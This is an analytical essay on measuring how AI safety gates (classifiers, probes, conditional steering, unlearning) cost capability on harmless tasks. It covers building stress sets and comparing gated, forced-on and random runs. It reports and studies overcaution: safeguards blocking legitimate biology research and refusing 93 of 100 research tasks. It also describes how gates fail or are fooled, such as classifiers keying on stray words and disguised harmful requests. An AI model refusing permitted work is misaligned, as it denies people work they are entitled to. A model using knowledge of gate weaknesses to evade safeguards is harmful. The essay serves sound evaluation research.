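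Anthropic divides the requests that Fable 5's gate blocks into clearly harmful ones, dual-use ones that could serve good or bad purposes, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. It calls blocks in the margin false positives, even though it makes them deliberately, but doesn't use that term for blocks on dual-use work such as virology, toxicology and drug development. Anthropic therefore considers the policy to be working as intended when it blocks a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, even though the researcher still loses an answer.

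Evaluators should therefore report detector errors, margin firings and dual-use blocks separately, because they need different remedies. Better training can reduce errors and allow a narrower margin, but even a perfect detector would block dual-use work until the developer changed the policy or gave researchers another form of access. Many of LatchBio's refusals were probably dual-use blocks. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and LatchBio tested Fable 5's successor on similar work.

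Anthropic justifies the wide margin partly by its judgment that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biology tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A single successful attempt could be catastrophic, while a false positive usually sends a user to a less capable model. Dangerous work can also look just like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Attackers who know this can disguise their requests, so a gate that blocked only openly dangerous requests would miss the most capable attackers.

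Anthropic also chose the wide margin so that most people could use Fable 5 immediately. It estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, not only biologists.

The researchers complain that the burden falls on a small group whose work matters a great deal. Anthropic itself believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, yet its gate withholds its best public model from much of that work. In LatchBio's results, Fable 5.1 refused 93 of the 100 tasks on TxBench-PP, even though, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model takes "important steps" towards addressing customers' feedback on safeguards and other matters. If a model could speed up the search for a treatment, blocking that work for months could also lead to deaths, although nobody could identify which people died because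 of the delay.

Researchers also have trouble planning around refusals they can't predict. Ali and colleagues argue that such refusals discourage research. The difference in refusal rates between Pi and Claude Code is strong evidence for this complaint. The tasks were equally dangerous in both tools, so danger can't explain why the refusal rate was three times as high in one of them. Some of those refusals probably took up researchers' time without making anyone safer.

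Special access programmes are meant to reduce the effect of safeguards on harmless requests. Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and life sciences research. OpenAI also describes its approach as conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It has a programme for select institutions that already have service agreements. Students and independent scientists may not qualify for either programme, and applicants who do qualify have to wait for approval.

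Whether the margin is too wide depends largely on how many additional harmful requests it stops for each additional false positive. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives that number. Suppose that widening the gate causes 10,000 more false positives for each additional harmful request it stops, and that each false positive wastes ten minutes of a user's time. Users would then lose about 1,700 hours for each additional harmful request stopped. That would be worthwhile if the request had even a small chance of leading to a pandemic, but not if the answer was already in a textbook. Anthropic could estimate the ratio by running a narrower and a wider gate in shadow mode on the same traffic and having experts review the requests that only the wider gate flags.

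## Building a test set that triggers the gate

To measure how much a rarely triggered safeguard reduces a model's capabilities, an evaluator needs many harmless tasks that trigger it, and ordinary benchmarks contain few. A stress set is a collection of harmless tasks with checkable answers, chosen because they trigger the safeguard or come close to doing so.

### How many flagged tasks a test needs

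Suppose an evaluator runs each flagged task with and without the intervention and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *ψ* be the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two answers is right. The difference between the two scores on a task is 1, 0 or −1. If the intervention doesn't change average accuracy, this difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of *ψ*, so the average difference over *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*ψ*/*n*).

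Now suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a loss of *δ* with 95% confidence. The measured loss has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below *δ*. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result (80% power), the evaluator needs a further 0.842 standard errors, so *δ* must equal 2.487 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 6.18 × *ψ* / *δ*²

To rule out a 3-point loss when 20% of the paired answers differ, the evaluator needs about 1,370 flagged tasks (6.18 × 0.2 / 0.03²). If the gate fires on 0.1% of requests, finding that many by random sampling would take about 1.4 million requests.

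| Loss to rule out | Flagged tasks if 10% of pairs differ | If 20% differ | If 40% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,180 | 12,400 | 24,700 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,370 | 2,750 |
| 5 points | 250 | 490 | 990 |
| 10 points | 60 | 120 | 250 |

A pilot run on about 100 flagged tasks gives a rough estimate of *ψ*. *ψ* is often high when the intervention switches to a fallback model, because two different models tend to get different questions wrong.

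These numbers apply if the true loss is zero. If it is 1 point, ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 3,090 tasks, because the gap between the true loss and the limit is only 2 points. If the true loss is 3 points or more, adding tasks won't help.

### Harmless prompts that trigger a real gate

The number of prompts needed to collect that many firings depends on the kind of prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on several sets of harmless prompts, including "hard negatives", which resemble harmful requests. Security experts chose and labelled the short hard negatives, such as questions about how a past data breach happened or requests to check code for flaws. The researchers also generated longer ones, which are conversations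 that develop the way an attack might but never become malicious.

The table shows how often the selected probe fired on each set, and how many prompts of that kind an evaluator would need to get 1,370 firings.

| Harmless prompts | Firing rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | 0.7% | 196,000 |
| Coding requests inside very long prompts | 1.23% | 111,000 |
| Short hard negatives | 6.71% | 20,400 |
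| Conversations that resemble attacks | 11.48% | 11,900 |

The last two rates are imprecise. The published percentages match 10 firings on 149 short hard negatives and 7 on 61 conversations, so the 95% intervals are roughly 3% to 12% and 5% to 22%.

The probe's threshold partly explains the difference between ordinary requests and hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts and short attacks, but no hard negatives. In their overall error measure, a false positive on an ordinary prompt counts 25 times as much as one on a hard negative, because they consider occasional firings on hard negatives acceptable.

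A detection test needs only a label for each prompt, but a capability test also needs a way to judge whether the model's answer is good.

### What public over-refusal sets measure

Researchers have published several sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure how often models refuse requests they should answer. One set, XSTest, has 250 handwritten prompts, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer model, Llama-3-70b, could answer nearly all of them properly.

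OR-Bench, a test set by Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm. They had a lightly restricted language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one as five harmless prompts. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. They also made a harder set of about 1,000 prompts, chosen from those that at least three of a group of leading models had refused.

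Most evaluations with these sets measure whether the model answers, not whether the safeguard makes its answers worse. The grading instructions for OR-Bench's hard set count any direct attempt as an answer, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the response is". A safeguard that replaced every flagged answer with a direct but wrong one could therefore get a perfect score.

Researchers usually test ability too, but on other prompts. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that fires when a model's predictions keep diverging from those of a small safety-trained model. The system then blends the two models' predictions for the next token. Shen and colleagues measured refusals on XSTest and on FalseReject, another set of harmless but sensitive requests, and measured ability on school mathematics and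 general instructions. If the blending made an answer to a sensitive-looking question worse without turning it into a refusal, the answer would still pass the refusal tests, and the mathematics test wouldn't include the question.

Many prompts in these sets have no single right answer. For example, OR-Bench includes a question about which motorcycle tricks could cause serious injury if done badly. Evaluators can still ask experts to compare the guarded and unguarded answers without knowing which is which, but this takes longer and gives noisier results than marking exam questions.

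A prompt that triggers one gate may not trigger another. Zhang and colleagues ran three openly available gates on text prompts, with 100 prompts in each set, and counted how many each gate blocked:

| Gate | Harmful requests | OR-Bench, hard set | OR-Bench, ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

If these rates hold for the whole hard set, WildGuard would fire on about 780 of its prompts and Llama Guard 3 on about 100. Neither number is enough to rule out a 3-point loss under the earlier assumptions.

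None of these figures estimates how often a gate would fire on real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues describe the hard set as a worst case. Even the ordinary set differs greatly from typical traffic, because OR-Bench's prompts began as rewrites of harmful requests.

### The five steps

An evaluator can build a stress set for a particular gate as follows:

1. Write down what the gate's policy allows.
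2. Collect harmless tasks with checkable answers from several sources.
3. Run the gate on all of them in shadow mode and sort them into bands by gate score.
4. Have experts label the tasks, and record where they disagree.
5. Set aside part of the collection that nobody uses to tune the gate.

The written policy defines which tasks count as harmless. For a cybersecurity gate, it might allow explaining past attacks and repairing the user's own code, but forbid writing a working attack on someone else's system. It should include borderline examples, and it should be dated because developers change their policies.

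Harmless tasks that the policy deliberately blocks, such as most biology questions when Fable 5 launched, belong in a separate group.

### Real traffic and expert questions

Flagged real traffic is the most representative source because it consists of the requests the safeguard affects. Reviewers first remove personal details and separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones. Mixing in some unflagged requests, without marking them, helps keep reviewers from assuming that everything they see is suspicious.

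Few real requests come with a correct answer. Coding requests are the main exception, since automated tests can check whether a program works. For other requests, an expert can write a similar task with a definite answer and confirm that it still triggers the gate.

Evaluators should also draw on traffic from more than one product, because people use different products in different ways. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another.

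Outsiders can't usually get this traffic, but they can use exam questions from the fields the gate covers. These questions already have answers and can trigger a gate often. For example, Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. But professionals rarely ask an AI model exam questions, and are more likely to want help with a lab protocol or a data file.

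### Adding alarming words to ordinary questions

Evaluators can also take an ordinary benchmark question and add a word from the guarded topic without changing the correct answer. The best evidence for this method comes from research on unlearning, or retraining a model to remove particular knowledge. Like developers of other safeguards, developers of unlearning methods check for side effects with ordinary benchmarks.

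In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a small open model after an unlearning method called RMU had removed knowledge that could help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The ordinary benchmark, MMLU, suggested almost no damage, with the unlearned model scoring 57.1% and the original 58.1%.

They then replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The term appears often in the text that RMU trained the model to forget. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The unlearned model's accuracy dropped by 28%, to near chance. The original model generally did better than before, perhaps because the new option was easy to rule out.

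The added word acted like a gate, although RMU has no separate one. RMU trains the model to produce disrupted activations when it reads text it is supposed to forget. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model learns to link individual words with this disruption, so one such word can spoil an unrelated answer.

Repeating the test with nine unlearning methods showed that accuracy dropped from the original model's by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two similar methods, and by 43.3% for six methods based on preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. Yet the RMU model had stayed within one point of the original on eight ordinary benchmarks.

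The altered questions also showed an improvement that ordinary benchmarks would have missed. When Dang and colleagues added random noise during training, RMU and the two similar methods recovered an average of about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on these questions, while scores on the eight ordinary benchmarks mostly changed by less than a point.

Results depend on which words the evaluator adds and where. A follow-up paper, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), added words picked at random from a long list of terms in the forgotten material. RMU's accuracy fell from 61% on the original questions to 50% on the altered ones, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO, one of the preference-based methods, fell only from 57.5% to 56.8%. In the tests by Dang and colleagues, the two versions of NPO lost 28% and 51% of their accuracy.

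The two teams trained their models differently, and rarer words may do less damage than "SARS-CoV-2". Hu and colleagues suggest that methods like NPO also make the model less likely to choose an answer containing a forgotten term. If so, putting the term in a wrong answer makes the question easier, which could hide damage. Evaluators should therefore try many words and put some of them in the question itself, where avoiding answers that contain the word doesn't help.

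Another way to add alarming material is to join two questions. Thaker and colleagues paired a question about something a model should have forgotten with one it should still answer, and one unlearned model refused to answer either. When Hu and colleagues did the same on three datasets, answers to the questions the models should still answer overlapped less with the original model's answers for every method they tested. They didn't report how well the original model handled the joined questions, so the format may have caused part of the drop. Running the unguarded model on every altered question, as Thaker and colleagues did with the swapped answers, separates the effect of the format from the effect of the intervention. In a stress set, both halves should be harmless, because otherwise a refusal might be correct.

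A good classifier may ignore a single irrelevant word. Shadow mode will show this before anyone spends time grading answers.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless one that are as similar as possible. For example, Cui and colleagues pair a question about breaking into a house with a version rewritten to come from someone who has lost their keys. For a cybersecurity gate, the harmful request could be to attack a flaw in a short program, and the harmless one to repair it. The repair request belongs in the capability test because automated tests can check the result. The attack request is useful only for checking that the gate can tell the two apart.

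The two requests shouldn't differ in ways that reveal which one is harmless. The model that rewrote OR-Bench's prompts often added words such as "safe" and "legal", or set the crime in a film, so Cui and colleagues had to tell it not to.

A clue can also come from the testing software. Thaker and colleagues examined an early version of ECO, an unlearning method that uses a classifier to decide which prompts to scramble. The software put a heading above every question, and the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which generally appeared only in the headings of harmless questions. Without the heading, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing. Real users don't write such headings, so a test that kept the headings would have badly underestimated the false-positive rate.

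### Long documents and agent runs

A gate can fire far more often on long inputs than on short ones, so a stress set of short questions can miss false alarms. Kramár and colleagues took harmless coding requests from their short test set and surrounded them with public code, making prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One experimental probe fired on 1.12% of the short requests but 82.14% of the long prompts. This probe scored a prompt by its most suspicious tokens, and a longer prompt has more tokens that might score high.

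An evaluator can make a long task easy to grade by asking about one function in a large program or one figure in a long report. For agents, the set should include tasks with automated tests and realistic files, since raw data may trigger a gate even when the instructions don't. An agent's whole attempt at a task should count as one item.

### Sorting, labelling and holding out

Once the tasks are ready, the evaluator runs the unguarded model on each several times, with the gate in shadow mode, and records the gate's scores.

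The evaluator then divides the range of scores into bands and adds tasks to any band that has too few. The set should include tasks that score just below the threshold, because they may trigger the gate if the threshold changes slightly or the model words its answer differently. The evaluator can also use them to check the claim that the safeguard leaves unflagged answers alone.

Accurate labels matter most for flagged tasks, because the gate is more likely to flag harmful prompts mislabelled as safe than harmless ones. OR-Bench's panel of three models accepted 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of prompts were harmful before this check, about 1.8% would be harmful after it. Suppose a gate fires on 90% of those harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. About a quarter of the prompts it flags would then be harmful, and refusing them would be correct.

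At least two experts should check each flagged task, without seeing the gate's decision, to decide whether the policy allows it and whether the answer key is correct. Cui and colleagues found that hired workers often lacked the knowledge to judge specialised prompts and did worse than a panel of models. Even people who knew the guidelines well misjudged about 5% of safe prompts and 8% of harmful ones.

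Experts will sometimes disagree because the policy is unclear. The evaluator should keep each expert's label and report the loss with and without the disputed tasks. If the loss comes mostly from disputed tasks, the developer may need to clarify the policy before retraining the gate.

The last step is to hold out some of the tasks so that developers can't tune the gate to them. Thaker and colleagues show how easy it is to tune to a test with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. They wrote a simple filter that refused whenever one of those authors' names appeared in the question or answer. It scored almost perfectly, although it would fail whenever someone referred to an author without using the full name. A developer could similarly stop a gate from firing on the exact tasks in a public stress set without helping users who have other tasks.

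Related tasks should all go in the same part of the split. If an evaluator makes five versions of one question and a developer tunes the gate on four of them, the fifth is no longer a fair test. Kramár and colleagues had to discard 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts because the underlying requests also appeared in their training data. Splitting the original questions before making variants avoids this problem.

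### Weighting the results back to real traffic

A stress set deliberately contains too many unusual tasks, so its average loss isn't the average loss for users. To correct this, the evaluator calculates the loss in each score band and weights it by that band's share of real harmless traffic. If *W* is a band's share of traffic and *d* is its average loss, then

conditional loss = (sum of *W* × *d* over flagged bands) / (sum of *W* over flagged bands)

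In this invented example, the gate fires at scores of 0.5 and above:

| Gate score | Share of harmless traffic | Tasks in the stress set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 99.000% | 100 | 0 points |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.900% | 300 | 0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.080% | 500 | 6 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.015% | 400 | 12 points |
| Above 0.9 | 0.005% | 500 | 20 points |

The flagged bands make up 0.1% of traffic. The weighted conditional loss is (0.080 × 6 + 0.015 × 12 + 0.005 × 20) / 0.1, or 7.6 points. A simple average over the 1,400 flagged tasks would give 12.7 points, because more than a third of those tasks come from a band that contains 5% of flagged traffic. The loss across all harmless traffic is 0.001 × 7.6, or 0.0076 points.

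Weighting also affects precision. If 20% of the paired answers differ in each flagged band, the standard error of the 7.6-point estimate is about 1.6 points. If the evaluator had divided the 1,400 tasks in proportion to traffic, with 1,120 in the band just above the threshold, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. Matching that precision with the original mix would take nearly twice as many tasks. However, the original mix gives a much better estimate of the loss in the highest band.

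The developer finds the traffic shares by running the gate in shadow mode on a random sample of requests. Nobody has to grade the answers, but the sample must be large because a million requests would contain only about 50 in the highest band. Reviewers also need to check some requests from each flagged band. If half of the requests in a band are harmful, the developer should halve that band's weight.

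Weighting by gate score can't correct every difference between the stress set and real traffic. A chemistry exam question and a request to debug laboratory software might get the same score, but the intervention could affect them differently. If evaluators have enough tasks, they can use separate score bands for each topic. They can also compare constructed tasks with real requests in the same band. If the performance losses clearly differ, evaluators should use the real requests to estimate the effect on users and keep the constructed tasks for finding failures.

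### Comparing two versions of a gate

A stress set built from requests that trigger one version of a gate will give a misleading comparison with another version. Suppose an old gate and a new one each fire on 100 of the same 100,000 harmless requests, but only 50 of those requests trigger both. On the 100 requests that triggered the old gate, the old gate fires every time and the new one fires half the time. The new gate seems to have halved the false-positive rate, even though the two rates are equal across all 100,000 requests.

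OR-Bench shows a similar effect with models' own refusals. Claude-3-opus's refusals helped determine which prompts went into the hard set, while those of Claude-3-haiku and GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 apparently did not.

| Model | Refused, full OR-Bench | Refused, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-opus | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 20.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 34.7% | 57.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 refused almost four times as often as Claude-3-opus on the full set, but Claude-3-opus refused much more often on the hard set. Cui and colleagues warn that their selection method amplifies refusal rates on the hard set and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

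Chance can produce the same illusion even when the gate hasn't changed. If some tasks trigger a gate on only half of attempts, tasks chosen because they triggered it once will trigger it less often when run again. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of attempts to choose tasks, then counting firings on new attempts for both versions.

To compare the gates fairly, the evaluator starts with a pool of tasks chosen without using either one. The evaluator then runs both gates on the whole pool in shadow mode and keeps every task that triggers at least one. In the example above, this gives 150 tasks, and each gate fires on 100 of them. The drop in biology-related fallbacks that Anthropic reported could be misleading if its testers chose requests that had triggered the old gate.

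Evaluators should also compare the two versions' overall losses on the same pool, not just their conditional losses. Suppose the old gate fires on 100 tasks and lowers the score by an average of 5 points on each, while the new gate fires on only 20 but lowers the score by an average of 10. The new gate has twice the conditional loss but less than half the overall loss.

Evaluators also need to add new tasks whenever the gate changes, because an old stress set mostly covers the old gate's mistakes. If the new version starts firing on harmless questions about a topic that never triggered the old one, the old set may contain no tasks that would reveal this problem.

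## Forcing the intervention on to measure what it does

A safeguard can lower scores on harmless tasks because its gate fires too often, because its intervention does too much damage when it acts, or for both reasons. A developer can fix the first fault by retraining or retuning the gate, but has to weaken or replace the intervention to fix the second. To tell the two faults apart, an evaluator has to bypass the gate and switch the intervention on.

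### Four runs on the same tasks

The evaluator gives the system the same harmless, gradable tasks under four conditions:

- **Off:** the intervention never acts, and the gate runs in shadow mode.
- **Gated:** the intervention acts when the gate fires, as it does in the product.
- **Forced on:** the intervention acts on every task.
- **Random:** the intervention acts on tasks drawn by lot, as many as the gate flags.

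In this invented example, the gate flags 100 of 1,000 tasks. The random row shows the average result over many draws.

| Run | Solved, 100 flagged tasks | Solved, 900 other tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 60 | 760 | 82.0% |
| Gated | 30 | 760 | 79.0% |
| Forced on | 30 | 715 | 74.5% |
| Random | 57 | 755.5 | 81.25% |

The gap between off and gated, 3 points, is the overall loss. The gap between off and forced on, 7.5 points, is how much the intervention lowers the score on an average task, whether or not the gate would have fired. The gap between off and random, 0.75 points, is the loss from a gate that fires just as often but on randomly chosen tasks.

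The gated run scores 2.25 points lower than the random one. The intervention acts on the same number of tasks in both, so the difference comes entirely from which tasks the gate picks:

random score − gated score = firing rate × (average loss on flagged tasks − average loss on all tasks)

Here that is 0.10 × (30 − 7.5), or 2.25 points. A positive result means that the gate tends to fire on the harmless tasks that the intervention damages most. A result near zero means that the gate does about as much damage on harmless tasks as it would by firing on them at random at the same rate. The result can also be negative if the intervention barely affects the flagged tasks.

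This safeguard has two problems. Its gate fires on 10% of harmless tasks, and its intervention halves the number of flagged tasks the model solves. If the intervention had lowered the solve rate on flagged tasks by only 1 point, the developer could just retrain the gate to fire less often on harmless tasks. If the gate had fired on 1 task in 1,000 but the loss were still 30 points, the developer would need to fix the intervention instead.

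When each task is a single answer, the evaluator needs only two of the four runs, off and forced-on, and saves the answers from both. To reconstruct the gated score, the evaluator uses the forced-on answer for each task where the gate's log shows that it fired, and the off answer for the rest. Choosing the forced-on tasks at random instead, and averaging the score over thousands of draws, gives the random score with almost no sampling noise.

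Testing an agent requires all four runs, because a firing at step 12 changes every later step. For a fair comparison, the random run switches the intervention on at steps drawn from the gated run's log, so that it matches the timing of the firings as well as their number. Otherwise the random run might intervene earlier and do more damage for that reason alone. Timing also matters if the gate can fire in the middle of an answer, because forcing the intervention on from the first word would overstate its effect on users.

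The forced-on score is easy to get for some interventions. It is zero for a refusal. For a fallback, it is the fallback model's own score, so Anthropic's published results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 already include three of the four runs: Mythos 5 (off), Fable 5 (gated) and Opus 4.8 (forced on). The fourth run, the random one, would score the 86.9% calculated earlier for typical flagged trials.

### Why the forced-on average can mislead

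Multiplying the firing rate by the forced-on loss can underestimate the overall loss. In the example, it predicts a loss of 0.75 points, a quarter of the true figure. The estimate is reliable only if the intervention affects flagged tasks as much as other tasks, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

A gate picks tasks by subject, and an intervention may affect subjects differently. Steering a model towards refusal might make it refuse a question about toxins but not change its answer to an arithmetic problem. Conversely, an intervention designed for text about weapons may do unusual damage to a poem, because it pushes the activations to values they never normally take. Difficulty also matters, since a model can't lose points on tasks it would have failed anyway.

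In data from Lee and colleagues, who introduced conditional activation steering in 2024, the same vector at the same strength affected harmless prompts about four times as much as harmful ones. With steering forced on, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 1.5 refused 80.6% of harmless prompts, up from 3.0%, so it refused about 80% of those it would otherwise have answered. Refusals of harmful prompts rose only from 80.7% to 84.4%, which is about 20% of those the unsteered model had answered.

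Those harmful prompts were the ones the model had already failed to refuse, so they may have been unusually resistant to steering. But the tasks that trigger a gate are also unusual. The forced-on loss therefore has to be measured on harmless tasks that the gate flags, so the evaluator needs a stress set.

### Conditional steering measured refusals only

Lee and colleagues ran three of the four conditions on seven open models. They tested the gate on 500 new instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

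| Model | Harmless: off | Harmless: forced on | Harmless: gated | Harmful: off | Harmful: forced on | Harmful: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| Zephyr Beta | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Danube 3 | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% |

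The gate made a large difference. With it, refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 6.6 points in any of the seven models.

The forced-on columns also show which part of each system was failing. NeuralDaredevil refused 99.1% of harmful prompts with steering always on but only 83.3% when the gate controlled it, so nearly all its misses came from the gate. Even with steering forced on, Danube 3 answered 23% of harmful prompts. A perfect gate would have raised its refusal rate by only about 7 points, and getting it to refuse the remaining prompts would have required a better steering vector.

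Lee and colleagues didn't report how often the gate fired, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts allow a rough estimate. If steering works as well on flagged harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general, the firing rate is the rise in refusals under the gate divided by the rise with steering forced on. That gives about 2% for Qwen 1.5 1.8B and 7% for Zephyr. Both figures are for everyday requests, such as one for two questions about computer networking, from the same collection as the gate's harmless training examples. The firing rate could be much higher on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

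None of this measures answer quality. Lee and colleagues sorted responses into refusals and non-refusals, using a small classifier and a list of phrases. Any response containing a listed phrase, such as "sorry", "harmful", "illegal" or "consequences", counted as a refusal. This method would therefore count a good answer about the consequences of a war as a refusal and fluent nonsense as a non-refusal.

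The larger Qwen model refused 390 of the 450 harmful prompts under the gate but only 380 with steering forced on. If steering could only add refusals, forcing it on could not have lowered the count. Strong steering may have garbled some responses so badly that the classifier no longer recognised them as refusals. Lee and colleagues note that steering too strongly can make text incoherent. Grading the answers to harmless prompts in the same three runs would have shown whether it did so here.

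### Gating one neuron at a time

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) does include capability tests. In ordinary conditional steering, a gate controls when to steer, and steering then changes every number in the activations at the chosen layer. GAPS adds a finer gate that selects which of those numbers, called neurons in the paper, to change.

A neuron has to pass two checks, the first of which is done once, in advance. Fereidouni and colleagues recorded each neuron's values on toxic and non-toxic text and calculated the probability that a random toxic example gives a higher value than a random non-toxic one. This probability is the neuron's score, and it is 0.5 if the neuron carries no information about toxicity. They kept only neurons whose score differed from 0.5 by more than seven times the amount expected from chance. With 700 examples of each kind, that means a score below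 about 0.39 or above 0.61.

The other check happens at every step of generation. GAPS fits one bell curve to the neuron's values on toxic text and another to its values on non-toxic text, and steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Together, the two checks add one factor, *m*, to the formula for conditional steering:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *g* · *m* · *v*

Here *g* is the ordinary gate, which replaces the switch *f*, and *m* is 1 for neurons that pass both checks and 0 for the rest.

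For a gate like this, firing is a matter of degree. A neuron with a score of 0.61 only just passes the first check. If both bell curves have the same width, about 42% of its values on non-toxic text lie on the toxic side, so the second check would let steering through at about 42% of steps on harmless text unless *g* stopped it. In DSAS, the existing method that gave the best results when combined with GAPS, *g* is the output of a probe and can take any value between 0 and 1. A probe's output is rarely exactly zero, so ordinary answers may change slightly too, and unflagged answers are no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

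Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods under a fixed capability budget. For each method, they tried a range of steering strengths and reported the lowest toxicity among those that kept two measures within limits:

- Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.
- The average probability that the model gave to the correct option on MMLU could fall by at most 3%.

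On Google's Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. Each rate comes from 5,000 continuations, ten for each of 500 prompts, so the toxic counts were 326, 176 and 24. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but it is the best result among the eight combinations of model, task and existing method tested. On Qwen-3 1.7B, adding GAPS to DSAS lowered toxicity from 4.06% to 2.32%.

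The capability tests almost certainly triggered the steering, because both measures changed. With GAPS, Gemma's average probability on MMLU fell from 0.586 to 0.569, just inside the limit of 0.568, and its perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.54. These results are better evidence than an unchanged score on a benchmark that never triggers the gate. But Fereidouni and colleagues didn't measure how often or how strongly steering acted on MMLU questions, and the limit applies only to the overall loss. A drop of 0.017 spread over all the questions would change hardly any answers, but if the whole drop came from a tenth of them, it would average 0.17 on those questions, enough to turn many right answers into wrong ones.

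A fixed budget of this kind also favours methods that seldom act on the benchmark. They can steer much harder before the average moves, and the extra damage falls on text that is rare in both MMLU and Wikipedia. One example is harmless text that quotes abuse, such as a moderator's report or a scene in a novel. Fereidouni and colleagues could test this by asking the model gradable questions about such passages with steering off, gated and forced on.

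Their experiments also lack a random control, which would steer as many neurons as GAPS does but choose them at random. It would show how much of the benefit comes from picking the right neurons and how much from disturbing fewer of them. They compared GAPS with a cruder rule that steers a neuron whenever its value lies in the usual range for toxic text. GAPS did better in all eight combinations, so the choice of neurons probably matters.

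### When the gate is right and the intervention still fails

A system that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect that it was harmful, or may have detected this and then failed to stop the answer. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) counted these two failures separately in three open models that refuse harmful requests in English but often answer them in languages with little training data, such as Amharic and Khmer.

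Their gate is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. When it labels a prompt harmful, the system adds a direction associated with harmfulness, which tends to make the model refuse. This raised the average refusal rate on harmful prompts in six such languages from 43.9% to 67.2%. The table divides the harmful prompts that the models still answered.

| Model | Harmful prompts still answered | Gate missed the prompt | Gate fired, but no refusal |
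|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,281 of 3,432 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 315 of 3,432 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,786 of 3,432 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better threshold could fix most of Gemma's failures but fewer than a third of Qwen's. In Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts correctly, and Qwen still answered more than half of them.

Forcing the intervention on confirmed the pattern on a separate set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages. Llama refused 16.2% of them with the intervention off, 60.4% with the gate, and 62.4% with the intervention forced on. Even a perfect gate would have raised Llama's refusal rate by only 2 points, and Qwen's and Gemma's by 3 to 4 points.

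The intervention may have ruined some of the answers classed as "fired, but no refusal", because Aziz and colleagues told their automated judge to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language responses as non-refusals. In a safety test, a ruined answer might count as a success, but on a harmless prompt it would be a loss of capability that a count of refusals misses.

On harmless prompts, refusals rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Aziz and colleagues measured how far each prompt's score lay from the gate's threshold. For Gemma, the average distance was 0.353 for harmless prompts that the model newly refused and 1.120 for those it still answered. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Any reasonably accurate gate would produce some gap, because the harmless prompts it flags by mistake tend to be the hardest to classify. A slightly higher threshold would prevent many of the new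 refusals, but the gate would then miss some harmful prompts that it now catches.

Their test of retained ability is weaker. They reported that scores on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, stayed the same or rose slightly. But the starting scores in the four languages tested ranged from 23.0% to 34.5%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so there was little accuracy to lose. The gate also presumably labelled nearly all of these questions harmless, in which case the system removes the harmfulness direction instead of adding it. The test would then have measured little of how adding the direction affects ability.

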